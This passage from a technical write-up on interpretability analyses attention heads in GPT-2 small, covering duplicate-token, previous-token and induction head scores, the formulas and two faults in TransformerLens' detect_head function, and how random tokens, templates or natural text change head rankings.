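| L3H0 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.01–0.33 | 0.00–0.32 | 0.02–0.34 |

Like L0H5, L0H1 attends to the current token by default, but it keeps at least 84% of its attention there even when an earlier copy is available. On this evidence it looks more like an identity head. The 100-token period may be partly responsible, because L0H1's attention to copies fades with distance. In short sentences, where the copy is only a few words back, it gives the copy about half of its attention. Testing several periods would help avoid underrating heads with a short reach.

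L3H0 scores nearly as high as L0H5 on attention to copies, but it behaves differently when there are almost no copies to attend to. In the first half, at most a third of its attention goes from a token to itself, so at least two thirds goes to earlier tokens, almost none of which match.

The bounds are tight for L0H5 and loose for L1H11, whose two scores account for less of its attention. Software that already computes the main diagonal could report its two halves separately, which would give $a$ and $b$ directly.

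#### What changes when the attention moves

When a head in layer 0 attends to an earlier copy of the same token instead of the current position, the information it collects changes little. The residual stream at this layer is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Both positions hold the same token, so the token part is the same apart from some rescaling, and the main difference is in the position part. L0H5 and L0H1 can therefore signal a repeat by passing on the copy's position, which fits the hypothesis that duplicate-token heads pass on positions.

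Wang and colleagues found a hint that the model uses the distance between the copies. They took the heads that carry the signal to the end of an IOI sentence and replaced their output with output from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two occurrences of the name. The model's margin in favour of the right name barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. If the signal had given the copy's absolute position, the longer openings should have disrupted it.

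### When a token has several earlier copies

On a sequence repeated once, each token in the second half normally has one earlier copy. In ordinary text, the fifth "the" has four earlier copies, so the definition of the score has to specify whether to count attention to all of them or only to the latest.

Suppose one head attends equally to all five occurrences of "the", including the current one, giving each 0.20. Another head gives 0.80 to the most recent earlier "the" and 0.20 to the current one.

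| Measure | Head that attends to every copy | Head that attends to the latest copy |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention to all earlier copies | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attention to the latest copy | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average over all earlier copies | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The total attention to earlier copies shows that both heads find them, but doesn't distinguish the heads. Counting only attention to the latest copy does distinguish them, but makes the head that spreads its attention evenly look weak. The average over cells is the worst choice here because both heads score low and still can't be told apart.

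L0H5 spreads its attention fairly evenly over earlier copies of the token, whereas L0H1 prefers nearby ones. A score that counted only the latest copy would therefore overstate L0H1's attention to duplicates relative to L0H5's.

Whether a score counts all earlier copies or only the most recent one also changes how much common words count. A token that occurs ten times in a text produces 45 pairs if each occurrence is matched with every earlier copy, but only nine if it is matched with the most recent earlier copy. A token that occurs twice produces one pair under either rule. If every pair has equal weight, an all-copies average largely measures attention between commas and between instances of "the".

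Common words also raise the even share, which is the attention earlier copies would get if a head attended equally to every token. If ten of the 100 tokens before a comma are also commas, a head with no preference gives them about 0.10 of its attention in total, and the most recent one about 0.01. A total of 0.10 would therefore be high for a rare word but no more than expected for this comma.

Scoring only the second occurrence of each token avoids the problem, because that occurrence has just one earlier copy, but this discards most of the data on common words. To test which copies a head attends to more, a researcher can instead repeat the random sequence twice, so that it appears three times. Each token in the last third then has earlier copies at offsets -100 and -200, and comparing attention on those two diagonals shows whether the head attends more to the nearer copy.

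### Testing for misses and false positives

A high duplicate-token score shows that a head attends to copies that exist. It doesn't show how the head responds to a word that merely resembles an earlier one. A test for this can use sentence triplets, which differ in a single word:

- an exact repeat, such as "The doctor arrived and the doctor sat down";
- no repeat, with "carpenter" in place of the second "doctor";
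- a synonym, with "physician" in place of the second "doctor".

The test measures attention from the second noun to the first. It counts a miss when the noun is repeated exactly but attention stays below a threshold, and a false positive when the nouns differ but attention exceeds that threshold. Synonym pairs help separate heads that match tokens from heads that match meanings.

With a threshold of 0.1, synonyms produce false positives in about 15% of cases for L1H11 and in none for L0H5. A finer test replaces the synonym with words of varying similarity to the original, measured by the cosine between their embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input). A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. L0H5 is the most exact of the three heads tested. At a cosine of 0.9, its attention falls to 17% of its level for an exact repeat, while L0H1's falls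 to 44% and L1H11's to 50%.

A fixed threshold treats strong and weak heads differently. At a threshold of 0.1, a head that gives exact copies 0.70 of its attention can lose six sevenths of that and still register a false positive, while a head that gives them 0.15 stops registering after losing just over a third. Dividing each head's attention by its own level for exact repeats, as in the percentages above, removes this difference.

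### The case of L3H0

The false-positive test is more doubtful when it covers a whole text instead of one earlier word. This version borrows an idea from Bloom filters, compact data structures that record a set of items and produce more false positives as they fill up. The text contains a growing number of different tokens, followed by one that matches none of them. The test counts a false positive if the head gives more than 0.1 of its attention to all the earlier tokens together.

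L0H1 and L0H5 give false positives in only 0% to 4% of cases, even after 180 different tokens. L1H11 reaches its maximum false-positive rate after about 20. L3H0's false-positive rate seemed at first to rise gradually with the number of different tokens, but a control that varied this number while holding the text length fixed showed that the rate depended on length. L3H0 was therefore reclassified from a repeat-detecting head to a general "prefix-attention" head.

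The control is sensible because length alone can push a head over the threshold. If a head gives the current token 900 times as much attention as each earlier token, the combined attention to earlier tokens passes 0.1 after 100 tokens, though each receives at most about a thousandth of the attention. False positives could therefore rise with length even if the head never matches the wrong token.

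Holding the length fixed doesn't remove the effect of a head's default target, however. The test measures attention from new tokens, which have no earlier copy, so a duplicate-token head falls back on its default. L0H5 and L0H1 pass because they default to the current token, which lies outside the prefix. Any head that defaults to the first position or spreads its attention over the text will fail, however accurately it finds copies.

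The scores from random tokens indicate that L3H0 is such a head. In the first half of those sequences, it gives earlier tokens at least 0.67 of its attention on average, which requires giving them more than 0.1 in at least 64% of the rows. Nearly all of those rows have no copy, so the test would count them as false positives. In the second half, however, the head gives 0.660 of its attention to the cell with the copy, about 95 times the share of roughly 0.007 that the cell would get if a head spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens.

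L3H0's default may be GPT-2's attention sink, since Ran-Milo and colleagues included layer 3 in the average they used to measure the sink. If the prefix total includes the first position, the sink alone could exceed the threshold. Reporting the first position separately from the rest of the prefix would show whether L3H0 attends to the text broadly.

Two further results count against the new label. L3H0's attention to an earlier word depends on how closely the two words match. It falls to 53% of the exact-repeat level at a cosine similarity of 0.9, and to background level by 0.4. In Wikipedia text, L3H0 gives the first occurrence of a repeated token about 15 times as much attention as positions without a match. The average ratio for comparison heads from the same layers is 0.6.

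There is also causal evidence that L3H0 helps detect repeated names. When Wang and colleagues removed L3H0 from the IOI circuit, after already removing L0H1 and L0H10, the margin in favour of the right name fell from 1.05 to 0.60. This would be odd if L3H0 had nothing to do with repeats, but it doesn't prove that the head works by matching tokens.

The evidence favours calling L3H0 a duplicate-token head with a default target in the prefix, at least on random tokens, though it drops to 50th of 144 heads in a ranking based on sentences with repeated names. A fairer false-positive test would keep the length and the rest of the text fixed, change one earlier token so that it either matches the last token or doesn't, and record the attention to that position. The default target would then affect both versions similarly, so the difference in attention would measure the head's response to the match.

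## Running the TransformerLens head detector

The function `detect_head` in TransformerLens computes previous-token and duplicate-token scores. It takes a model, a text and the name of a head type, and returns one number per head. These numbers are easy to misread because the highest possible score depends on the text and some options change what the score measures. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) contains the full source code and marks which lines the library's automatic tests run.

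### From a text to one number per head

`detect_head` works in five steps:

1. It converts the text to tokens. The model's default setting determines whether a BOS token goes in front, because `detect_head` has no option for this.
2. It builds a target table with one row and one column per token. Target cells hold 1 and all other cells hold 0.
3. It runs the model once and stores every head's attention pattern. A caller who has already run the model on the same text can pass in the stored patterns, called the cache, and skip this step.
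4. It compares each head's attention pattern with the target table.
5. It returns a grid of scores with one row per layer and one column per head.

For previous-token heads, the 1s in the target table fill the diagonal just below the main one. For duplicate-token heads, the code compares every token ID with every other, then clears the main diagonal, where each token matches itself, and everything above it. The remaining 1s mark all earlier copies of a token, not only the latest. In the six-token example "[BOS] the cat saw the cat", the previous-token table has five 1s and the duplicate-token table has two. A third built-in table, for induction heads, is the duplicate-token table shifted one column to the right.

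Callers can also supply their own table, as long as every cell above the main diagonal is 0. This rules out searching for next-token heads like those found in BERT. The text must have at least two tokens and be shorter than the model's context window, so GPT-2 small, with a window of 1,024 tokens, accepts at most 1,023. If the caller asks for only some of the heads, the others get a score of -1, and anyone averaging over the grid has to remove those scores first.

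### The "mul" and "abs" formulas

The default comparison, "mul", is the share of the head's attention that falls on target cells. With $T$ for the target table and $A$ for the attention pattern,

$$\text{mul}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,A^{h}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^{h}_{ij}}$$

Each of the $n$ rows sums to 1, so the denominator is $n$ unless the caller excludes something.

The alternative, "abs", is 1 minus the mean absolute difference per row:

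$$\text{abs}(h) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\left|A^{h}_{ij} - T_{ij}\right|$$

In the six-token example, the previous-token cells hold 2.80 of the head's total attention of 6, so the "mul" score is 2.80/6, or 0.467. For "abs", the head puts 3.20 of its attention on cells where the table has 0, and its attention on the five cells where the table has 1 adds up to 2.20 less than 5. The total difference is 5.40, or 0.90 per row, so the score is 1 − 0.90, or 0.10.

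| Head type | Target cells | Attention on them | "mul" | "abs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 5 | 2.80 | 0.467 | 0.100 |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | 0.40 | 0.067 | -0.200 |

The two scores look very different, but with a table of 0s and 1s they contain the same information. Let $K$ be the number of target cells and $M$ the attention on them. The cells outside the target contribute $n - M$ to the total difference and the target cells contribute $K - M$, which gives

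$$\text{abs}(h) = 1 - \frac{n + K - 2M}{n} = 2\,\text{mul}(h) - \frac{K}{n}$$

On any one text, $K/n$ is the same for every head, so both formulas rank the heads in the same order. The TransformerLens documentation recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work. But with the built-in tables and no exclusions, "abs" is no more precise, and the code rounds its scores to three decimal places.

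"abs" is useful when the caller supplies a table containing fractions. Suppose a researcher predicts that a head gives 0.2 of its attention to one token and 0.8 to another. A head that does exactly this scores 1 on that row under "abs". A head that splits its attention evenly between the two tokens scores 0.4, and a head with the two weights swapped scores -0.2. "mul" gives all three heads the same score when both tokens are marked as targets.

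### Score ceilings

A perfect previous-token head can't score 1 on the built-in test. The first token has no previous token, so the attention in row 0 is always off target. The best possible "mul" score is 5/6, or 0.83, on six tokens and 0.99 on 100 tokens, so this limit hardly matters outside very short texts.

The maximum score for duplicate-token heads is much lower, because only two of the six tokens in the example have an earlier copy. A head that puts all its attention on the copy when there is one, and otherwise attends to BOS, scores 2/6, or 0.33.

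For the general case, let $R$ be the number of rows with at least one target cell. Each of these rows can contribute at most 1, so "mul" can't exceed $R/n$. In the duplicate-token table, a row has a target unless it is the first occurrence of its token. If the text has $U$ distinct tokens, counting BOS, then $R = n - U$ and

$$\text{mul}_{\text{dup}}(h) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{U}{n}$$

The example has four distinct tokens out of six, which again gives 2/6.

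Longer texts tend to repeat more of their words, so the ceiling usually rises with length. If a head gives 0.50 of its attention to earlier copies whenever there are any, it scores 0.10 on a 100-token text with 80 distinct tokens and 0.30 on a 1,000-token text with 400 distinct tokens, even though it behaves the same way on both.

Dividing by the ceiling removes this difference:

$$\frac{\text{mul}(h)}{R/n} = \frac{M}{R}$$

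The result is the average attention to targets over the rows that have a target, which is 0.50 for both texts here. In the six-token example, division changes 0.467 to 0.56 and 0.067 to 0.20, which are the averages over the P and D cells. When a token has several earlier copies, the corrected score counts the total attention to all of them. A researcher with several texts should divide each score by that text's ceiling before averaging, and leave out any text without repeats, because its ceiling is 0.

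By the same reasoning, the maximum "abs" score is $(2R - K)/n$, which can be negative when a token has many earlier copies. For example, if a comma occurs ten times in a 100-token text and nothing else repeats, the nine later commas have 45 target cells between them. A perfect duplicate-token head then scores 0.09 under "mul" and -0.27 under "abs". A head that puts no attention on earlier copies scores -0.45 under "abs".

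This happens because the built-in table holds a 1 for every earlier copy, so some of its rows add up to more than 1 and no attention pattern can match them. The "abs" score can therefore fall below its documented range of -1 to 1. For example, 50 commas in a 1,000-token text produce 1,225 target cells, so a head that puts no attention on earlier copies scores about -1.2 or lower. Anyone who has only the "abs" score can recover "mul" by adding $K/n$ and halving the result, then divide "mul" by the ceiling.

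### What the exclusion options do

The option `exclude_bos` sets the first column of the attention pattern to 0, and `exclude_current_token` does the same to the main diagonal. Under "mul", the excluded attention disappears from the denominator as well as the numerator. The six-token example gives these "mul" scores:

| Setting | Attention left | Previous-token | Duplicate-token |
|---|---|---|---|
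| No exclusion | 6.00 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
| `exclude_bos` | 3.35 | 0.627 | 0.119 |
| `exclude_current_token` | 4.35 | 0.644 | 0.092 |
| Both | 2.70 | 0.778 | 0.148 |

`exclude_bos` addresses the ceiling problem, but it also inflates the scores of weak heads. The perfect duplicate-token head that attends to BOS when there is no copy rises from 0.33 to 1.00, because the only attention left is on copies. A head that always gives 0.99 of its attention to BOS and only 0.01 to the copy also rises to 1.00.

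| Head on the six-token text | "mul" | "mul", no BOS | "abs" | "abs", no BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention to the copy, otherwise BOS | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 to BOS and 0.01 to the copy, otherwise BOS | 0.003 | 1.00 | -0.33 | 0.67 |

With BOS excluded, "mul" measures the share of the *remaining* attention that goes to targets, however little remains. This is useful for finding heads with a rare trigger, but it can't show whether a head attends to copies strongly. The denominator can, because it is the total attention left after the exclusion, which is 2.00 for the first head and 0.02 for the second. `detect_head` doesn't return the denominator, so the researcher must compute it separately.

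"abs" separates the two heads but scores the second too high. It leaves out differences in the BOS column but still divides by all $n$ rows, so attention to BOS does not lower the score. If ten tokens in a 100-token text have one earlier copy each, a head that attends only to BOS scores 0.90 as a duplicate-token head.

The same problem affects `exclude_current_token`, and it can reorder real heads. On a 200-token repeated random sequence, a head's total attention to copies is 100 times its duplicate-token score, and its total attention to the current token is 200 times its identity score. The scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues reported for GPT-2 small therefore imply roughly these results from `detect_head`:

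| Head | "mul", no exclusion | "mul", current token excluded | Share of attention left |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 36% |
| L3H0 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 84% |
| L0H1 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 8% |

Excluding the current token raises L0H1's score from far below L3H0's to far above it. L0H1's score of 0.81 is correct for the 8% of its attention that goes to other tokens, but L3H0 gives about five times as much total attention to copies of the current token.

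`exclude_bos` also clears the first column whether or not it holds a BOS token. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* describes tokenisation as following an explicit BOS instruction if there is one, and a default otherwise. `detect_head` passes no instruction, so the default applies. If a model adds no BOS by default, `exclude_bos` removes attention to the first real word, including attention from later copies of it.

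### Two hazards in the code

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* (2025) lists the code as of February 2025. The code has two faults that can produce wrong scores without a warning. Both remain in the code of 17 April 2026, when version 3.0 came out.

The first fault affects lists of texts. Given a list and a built-in head type, `detect_head` calls itself once per text and averages the results, but it drops the exclusion options, the choice of "abs", the selection of heads and any cache. A caller who asks for "abs" with BOS excluded gets "mul" scores with BOS included, for every head. Even a one-item list triggers the fault. With `exclude_bos` on, the six-token example has a duplicate-token score of 0.119 as a plain string and 0.067 as a one-item list. Calling the function separately for each text avoids the problem.

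The second fault is that, under "mul", the exclusion options write 0s directly into the cached attention pattern. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) shows that the cache returns the stored pattern, not a copy, so the 0s stay there. This doesn't matter when `detect_head` runs the model, because it discards the patterns afterwards. But if the caller supplied the cache, every later analysis of those patterns uses the altered values. In the six-token example, a call with `exclude_bos` followed by an ordinary call on the same cache gives a previous-token score of 0.627 both times, when the second should be 0.467. An "abs" score computed next would be 0.308 instead of 0.100. The "abs" option doesn't alter the cache, since it writes its 0s into a separate table of differences.

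Later releases may differ. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026), a package listing, already showed version 3.1.0 on 30 April 2026. To test any version for the first fault, users can score the same text as a string and as a one-item list, with `exclude_bos` on, and compare the results. To test for the second, they can pass in a cache with `exclude_bos` on and check whether the rows of its attention patterns still sum to 1.

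Researchers can also avoid both faults by calling the module's smaller functions directly. One function builds the target table from a set of tokens, and another compares a single attention pattern with a table. Researchers can then set every option themselves in a short loop over texts and heads, provided the loop passes a copy of each pattern.

### Averaging a diagonal directly

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, which retraces the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with quick methods, doesn't use `detect_head`. It finds three early heads that matter at the repeated name. L3H0 attends to the name's earlier copy, while L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the word after that copy. To classify these heads, the notebook draws two sequences of 100 random tokens, repeats each once, and runs the model on the token IDs without a prepended BOS token. It then averages the matching diagonals of the attention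 patterns to get previous-token, duplicate-token and induction scores.

The results identify L3H0 as a duplicate-token head and the other two as induction heads. The notebook prints scores for the first three heads of the first three layers. L2H2 has a previous-token score of 0.482 and L0H1 has a duplicate-token score of 0.132. Yamagiwa and colleagues got 0.133 for L0H1 from 128 sequences, so two sequences were enough to get nearly the same score for this head.

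Scores from this method can reach 1 because it skips the rows without a target. On the same sequences, `detect_head` would give L0H1 a "mul" score of about 0.066. Dividing that score by `detect_head`'s ceiling of 0.5 makes the two methods agree, apart from the effect of accidental repeats among the random tokens, which only `detect_head` counts as targets.

The diagonal method also avoids a problem with random tokens. `detect_head` accepts text, so a researcher would have to convert the random tokens to text, which the tokeniser would then split again. The tokeniser may split the text differently, and the two halves may then no longer match token for token.

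The sign of the diagonal offset depends on the order of the dimensions in the code. The exploratory demo names the key dimension first, so it uses positive offsets. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which scores only induction heads, names the query dimension first and uses a negative offset. Both are correct, but combining the offset from one with the dimension order from the other selects a diagonal above the main one. The causal mask makes all attention there 0, so every head would score 0.

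### Settings to report

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduced TransformerBridge, a new way of loading models, and announced plans to remove the older HookedTransformer class in the next major version. The code of `detect_head` names HookedTransformer as its input, but it should also run on TransformerBridge, because the TransformerLens migration guide lists the calls it relies on as unchanged. By default, HookedTransformer also rescales and centres some of a model's weights on loading, while TransformerBridge leaves them as they are. These adjustments preserve the model's output and should barely affect attention patterns, but reporting which class loaded the model lets others check this.

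A published score from `detect_head` or a diagonal average should come with:

- the model, the library version and the loading class;
- the texts or token sequences, with their number and lengths, and whether a BOS token came first;
- the target table, or the offset of the diagonal;
- the formula ("mul", "abs" or the average over target cells);
- any exclusions, with the share of attention left after them;
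- the ceiling for each text, and whether the scores are already divided by it;
- whether the texts went in singly or as a list, and whether several calls shared a cache.

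## Choosing the diagnostic input: random tokens, templates or natural text

A head's score depends on the diagnostic input, the text or token sequence used to compute it, as well as on the head and the scoring formula. L1H11 in GPT-2 small gives 48% of its attention to a token's earlier copy in short English sentences, but 3% in a repeated random sequence. A researcher using the sentences would list it among the model's strongest duplicate-token heads, but would probably leave it out if they used the random tokens instead.

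### What each kind of input controls

Researchers mostly use four kinds of input:

| Input | What the researcher controls | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated random tokens | No grammar, no phrases, almost no repeats | Heads that respond to real words look inactive |
| Repeated random sequence | Each token in the second half has one copy at a known distance | The copy is always at the same offset, with the same neighbours |
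| Templated sentences | The sentence frame, the repeated word and its distance | There are few frames, and often only one kind of word |
| Corpus text | Only the choice of source | Grammar, word frequency and distance all vary together |

Unrepeated random tokens are a good input for measuring previous-token scores. In English, the previous token is often grammatically linked to the current one, as an adjective is to the noun after it, so a head that attends to grammatically related tokens can get a high previous-token score. Random tokens have no grammar, so a head that still gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token can't be relying on grammar.

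In a repeated random sequence, the repetition is the only meaningful pattern. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on such sequences. They stress that an induction head applies a rule that works for any tokens, rather than a memorised table of common phrases. The two explanations are hard to tell apart on English text, because many of the phrases that recur in a text are also common in the training data.

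Templates use real words in a fixed arrangement. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates for the IOI task, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They filled the slots with 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects, all one token long so that positions line up. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped. The repeated name comes about 6 to 12 tokens after its first mention.

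The main advantage of templates is that they allow a matched control. Wang and colleagues used the same templates to make a second set of sentences, each with three different names. This removes the repetition but keeps the grammar and positions the same, so a consistent change in attention must come from the names.

Corpus text, such as web pages or encyclopedia articles, gives each behaviour the weight it has in normal use. About one in twenty English words is "the", but a uniform draw from 20,001 tokens has a 1 in 20,001 chance of producing it. A head that mainly handles "the" could therefore matter a great deal to the model but contribute almost nothing to a score on random tokens.

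### Three recipes for random tokens

"Random tokens" can mean different things, as three published recipes show:

| Recipe | Tokens before the repeat | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | The vocabulary without its commonest and rarest tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 | The whole GPT-2 vocabulary |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | 100 | Token IDs 0 to 20,000 |

GPT-2's token IDs run from 0 to 50,256, and tokens with higher IDs tend to be rarer. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a rank correlation of -0.725 between a token's ID and its frequency in 9 billion tokens of web text. They used only IDs up to 20,000 to avoid the rarest tokens. TransformerLens uses the same upper limit but starts at 100, which skips single letters and digits.

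Some very rare tokens are "glitch tokens", which hardly occur in the training text, so the model never learned good vectors for them. A head that finds copies by comparing token vectors may behave oddly on them. Yamagiwa and colleagues list 141 glitch tokens in GPT-2, of which 107 have IDs above 20,000. A draw of 100 tokens from the whole vocabulary includes at least one glitch token about 24% of the time. Limiting the draw to IDs below 20,000 reduces this only to about 16%, and mainly excludes some 30,000 tokens that are merely rare.

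The choice of range may affect rankings when scores are close. Wang and colleagues found that L4H11 and L2H2 had the two highest previous-token scores in GPT-2 small. On the lower range, Yamagiwa and colleagues also had L4H11 far ahead, at 0.988, but L2H2 came fourth at 0.485, behind L3H7 at 0.533 and L6H8 at 0.490. L4H11's place is therefore secure, but the order of the next few heads is uncertain. The two studies may differ in other ways too, so finding the cause would require running both ranges with the same code.

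When a sequence is repeated, the distance from each token to its earlier copy equals the sequence's length, so L0H1, which attends more to nearby copies, should score higher with Olsson and colleagues' 25-token sequences than with 100-token ones.

### What a fixed period ties together

In a sequence with a period of 100, the token 100 positions back is the same as the current token. A head that always attended 100 positions back, whatever was there, would therefore get a perfect duplicate-token score. Heads are unlikely to attend mostly to exactly that offset, but they often attend mostly to the last few positions, so the problem is more serious with short periods.

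Varying the period separates fixed-offset heads from heads that match tokens. With periods of 10, 25 and 100, a fixed-offset head can score high on at most one, while a head that matches tokens should score above chance on all three, though perhaps lower at longer distances. Unrepeated random tokens provide another check. If a head gives 0.40 of its attention to offset -10 when the period is 10, and 0.35 to the same offset when nothing repeats, the repetition accounts for only about 0.05 of that attention.

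Templates can have the same fault. In "The chapter was noted and the chapter was confirmed", the copy is five tokens back, and it stays there if another noun replaces both uses of "chapter". The right comparison is between attention to the copy and attention to the same position in a sentence where the nouns differ. Attention to a randomly chosen earlier position is a weaker baseline, because a head that prefers offset -5 would still attend more to the copy than to a random position.

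In a repeated sequence, each token from the second token of the repeat onwards has the same preceding token as its earlier copy, and usually many more matching tokens before that. A head that attends to positions where the *previous* token matches the one before the current token would therefore attend to the copy and be mistaken for a duplicate-token head.

Induction heads that score alike on repeated random tokens can behave differently on ordinary text. L5H1 and L5H5 have induction scores of 0.936 and 0.927 on repeated random tokens. On ordinary text, L5H1 mostly attends to a continuation when at least two tokens before it match, while one match is usually enough for L5H5. When researchers altered real examples so that only one token matched, L5H1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05. The random-token test can't reveal this difference because nearly every token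 in the repeat has a long match.

If the second half of the sequence is shuffled, each token still has one copy, but at a varying distance and usually with different neighbours. With 100 tokens in each half, the distances range from 1 to 199, so one set of sequences also shows how attention changes with distance. However, only about 70 of the 12,800 copies in 128 shuffled sequences would be within ten tokens of the original, so a researcher interested in nearby copies should add shorter sequences.

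Shared neighbours can't inflate the raw scores of L0H1 and L0H5, because the inputs to layer 0 encode only tokens and positions. L3H0 is in a later layer and could in principle use information about the neighbours, so a shuffled test would be most informative for heads like it.

### Heads found in sentences and tested on random tokens

Wang and colleagues first found the heads of the IOI circuit by replacing parts of the model's activations on IOI sentences and measuring how the prediction changed. They then ran the early heads on repeated sequences of random tokens to check whether the labels they had given those heads held outside the task. This is a stronger test than measuring attention again on the sentences that produced the labels.

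The scores on random sequences supported most of the labels. The previous-token heads L4H11 and L2H2 had the highest previous-token scores of all 144 heads. The duplicate-token heads L3H0 and L0H1 were among the top three on the duplicate-token score, and the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 were among the top five on the induction score. Names, grammar and topic can't explain these results, because the sequences had none of them in any regular form.

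L0H10 was the exception: it didn't stand out on random tokens, although it responds to repeated names in both IOI sentences and web text. Wang and colleagues had found it by looking for heads that affect where the later, signal-carrying heads attend. They called it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because, on IOI sentences, it also attends noticeably to the words between the two mentions of a name.

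The difference could be due to distance rather than names. Wang and colleagues also observed that L0H10 attends to duplicates within a short range on web text. The earlier copy is about 6 to 12 tokens back in the IOI sentences and 100 back in the random sequences. A head that attended to nearby duplicates of *any* token, not only names, would also have passed on the sentences and failed on the random sequences.

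A researcher could settle this with the same 100 first names by putting ten of them in random order, repeating the list, and measuring attention to the copies at distance 10. Repeating all 100 names would test distance 100, and repeating ten random tokens would test a different kind of token at distance 10. If L0H10 responds to names at both distances and to random tokens at neither, it is a head for repeated names. If it responds to both names and random tokens at distance 10, its range explains the failure.

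The random-token test still showed that L0H10 is not a general-purpose duplicate detector with unlimited reach, which the IOI sentences could not have shown. But the head does detect some duplicates. Yamagiwa and colleagues, who relied on the random-token ranking, replaced L0H10 with L0H5 in their list of duplicate-token heads. That is reasonable for a list of general duplicate-token heads, but not for a list of the heads that detect repeated names in the IOI task.

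### The same four heads on two inputs

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, measured attention to earlier copies in 100 English sentences that repeat a content word, such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". (The false-positive tests discussed earlier come from the same work.) The scores differ sharply from Yamagiwa and colleagues' scores on repeated random tokens:

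| Head | Attention to the copy, English sentences | Attention to the copy, repeated random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.030 |
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.133 |
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.703 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 0.660 |

The two heads that score highest on the sentences score lowest on the random tokens, and L3H0 moves from last to a close second. Averaging the columns would hide these changes in rank, since L0H5 is the only head that scores well on both.

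The inputs differ in length. The second "doctor" in the example is the eighth token, so an even split would give each position 0.125, while an even split in the second half of a 200-token sequence gives about 0.007. But competition from extra tokens can't explain what happens to L1H11. Adding tokens lowers any two weights in a row by the same proportion, so the ratio between them depends only on their raw scores.

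In the sentences, L1H11 gives 0.478 of its attention to the copy, so the current token can get at most 0.522, about 1.1 times as much. On random tokens, the current token gets at least 0.80 in the second half and the copy gets 0.030, a ratio of at least 27. These ratios are approximate because they use averages, but the change is far too large for length to produce, so the raw scores must differ between the two inputs.

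Distance and the type of token could each be responsible. The first "doctor" is six tokens back, compared with 100 in the random sequences. L0H1 prefers nearby copies, so distance probably explains part of its drop. The sentences also repeat common English words in a normal setting, while the random sequences repeat arbitrary tokens, including word fragments and punctuation. For L1H11, only two of the four combinations have a score:

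| Repeated token | Copy about 6 tokens back | Copy 100 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| Word in an English sentence | 0.478 | unknown |
| Random token among random tokens | unknown | 0.030 |

An experiment to fill the gaps could use 200-token texts, half English and half random tokens, with a chosen token at position 150 and its only earlier copy at position 144 or 50. If L1H11's attention to the copy in English text stayed at about 0.48 at the longer distance, distance could not be the cause of its low score on random tokens. If its attention fell to about 0.03 there and rose to about 0.48 in random text with the copy six positions back, distance would explain the whole difference. Intermediate results would show how much distance and text type each contribute.

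The experiment should also put the same words in both kinds of text. Otherwise a difference between the English and random texts could come from the repeated word or from its surroundings. For L0H1 and L0H5, the surrounding tokens can affect attention to the repeated word only by taking a share of it, while attention in L1H11 and L3H0 can also depend on information that earlier heads have moved.

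L0H5 and L3H0 score lower on the sentences, although a preference for nearby copies would raise their scores. Part of the reason may be that Balogh averaged over all 238 repeated tokens in the 100 sentences. If each sentence contributes one repeated content word, the other 138 are mostly words like "the". A head that responds less to function words would then get a lower average than if only content words like "doctor" were counted.

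L3H0 ranks second of 144 heads on Yamagiwa and colleagues' random tokens, but 50th in the ranking Balogh reports for the IOI duplicate-token procedure. The shared neighbours in the random sequences might also contribute to this difference. L3H0 may attend most strongly to an earlier copy of a token when the tokens before the two copies also match, as they nearly always do in a repeated sequence. If so, shuffling the second half of the sequence would lower L3H0's score but leave L0H5's score for copies at similar distances roughly unchanged.

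### What ordinary text brings out

Balogh also scored the four heads for selectivity on 761 Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens. Selectivity here is the attention from a token's second occurrence to its first, divided by the attention to positions without a repeat. The passages supplied 35,998 pairs.

| Head | Selectivity, English sentences | Selectivity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 146 | 49 |
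| L0H5 | 74 | 54 |
| L1H11 | 53 | 23 |
| L3H0 | 51 | 15 |

All four heads still favour copies by a wide margin, so this preference was not a quirk of the constructed sentences. Balogh attributes the lower figures to common function words, which repeat often in natural text. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why L0H1 lost two thirds of its selectivity and L0H5 only about a quarter. Greater distances between the copies would reduce L0H1's selectivity more than L0H5's. Splitting the 35,998 pairs by distance and by word type would show which explanation is right, and there are enough pairs to do it.

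Ordinary text can also reveal behaviours that nobody set out to measure. Because HeadVis works with ordinary text, a researcher can go from a head's score to the passages where it attends most strongly. Luger and colleagues found the three behaviours of their Claude Haiku 3.5 head by browsing such passages. Earlier work at Anthropic had studied the head's attention between line breaks, which helps the model track the width of a line. The head's links between the pieces of split words and years, such as "interpret" and "ability", were discovered only through the ordinary examples.

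Random tokens would hide attention between the pieces of a split word or year, because matching pieces would almost never be adjacent. If 100 of 20,001 tokens could complete a given word piece, a random draw would supply one of them 0.5% of the time. A head that always attended from the second piece to the first would then gain at most 0.005 on its previous-token score. In ordinary text where one token in ten continues a split word, the same head could gain 0.10.

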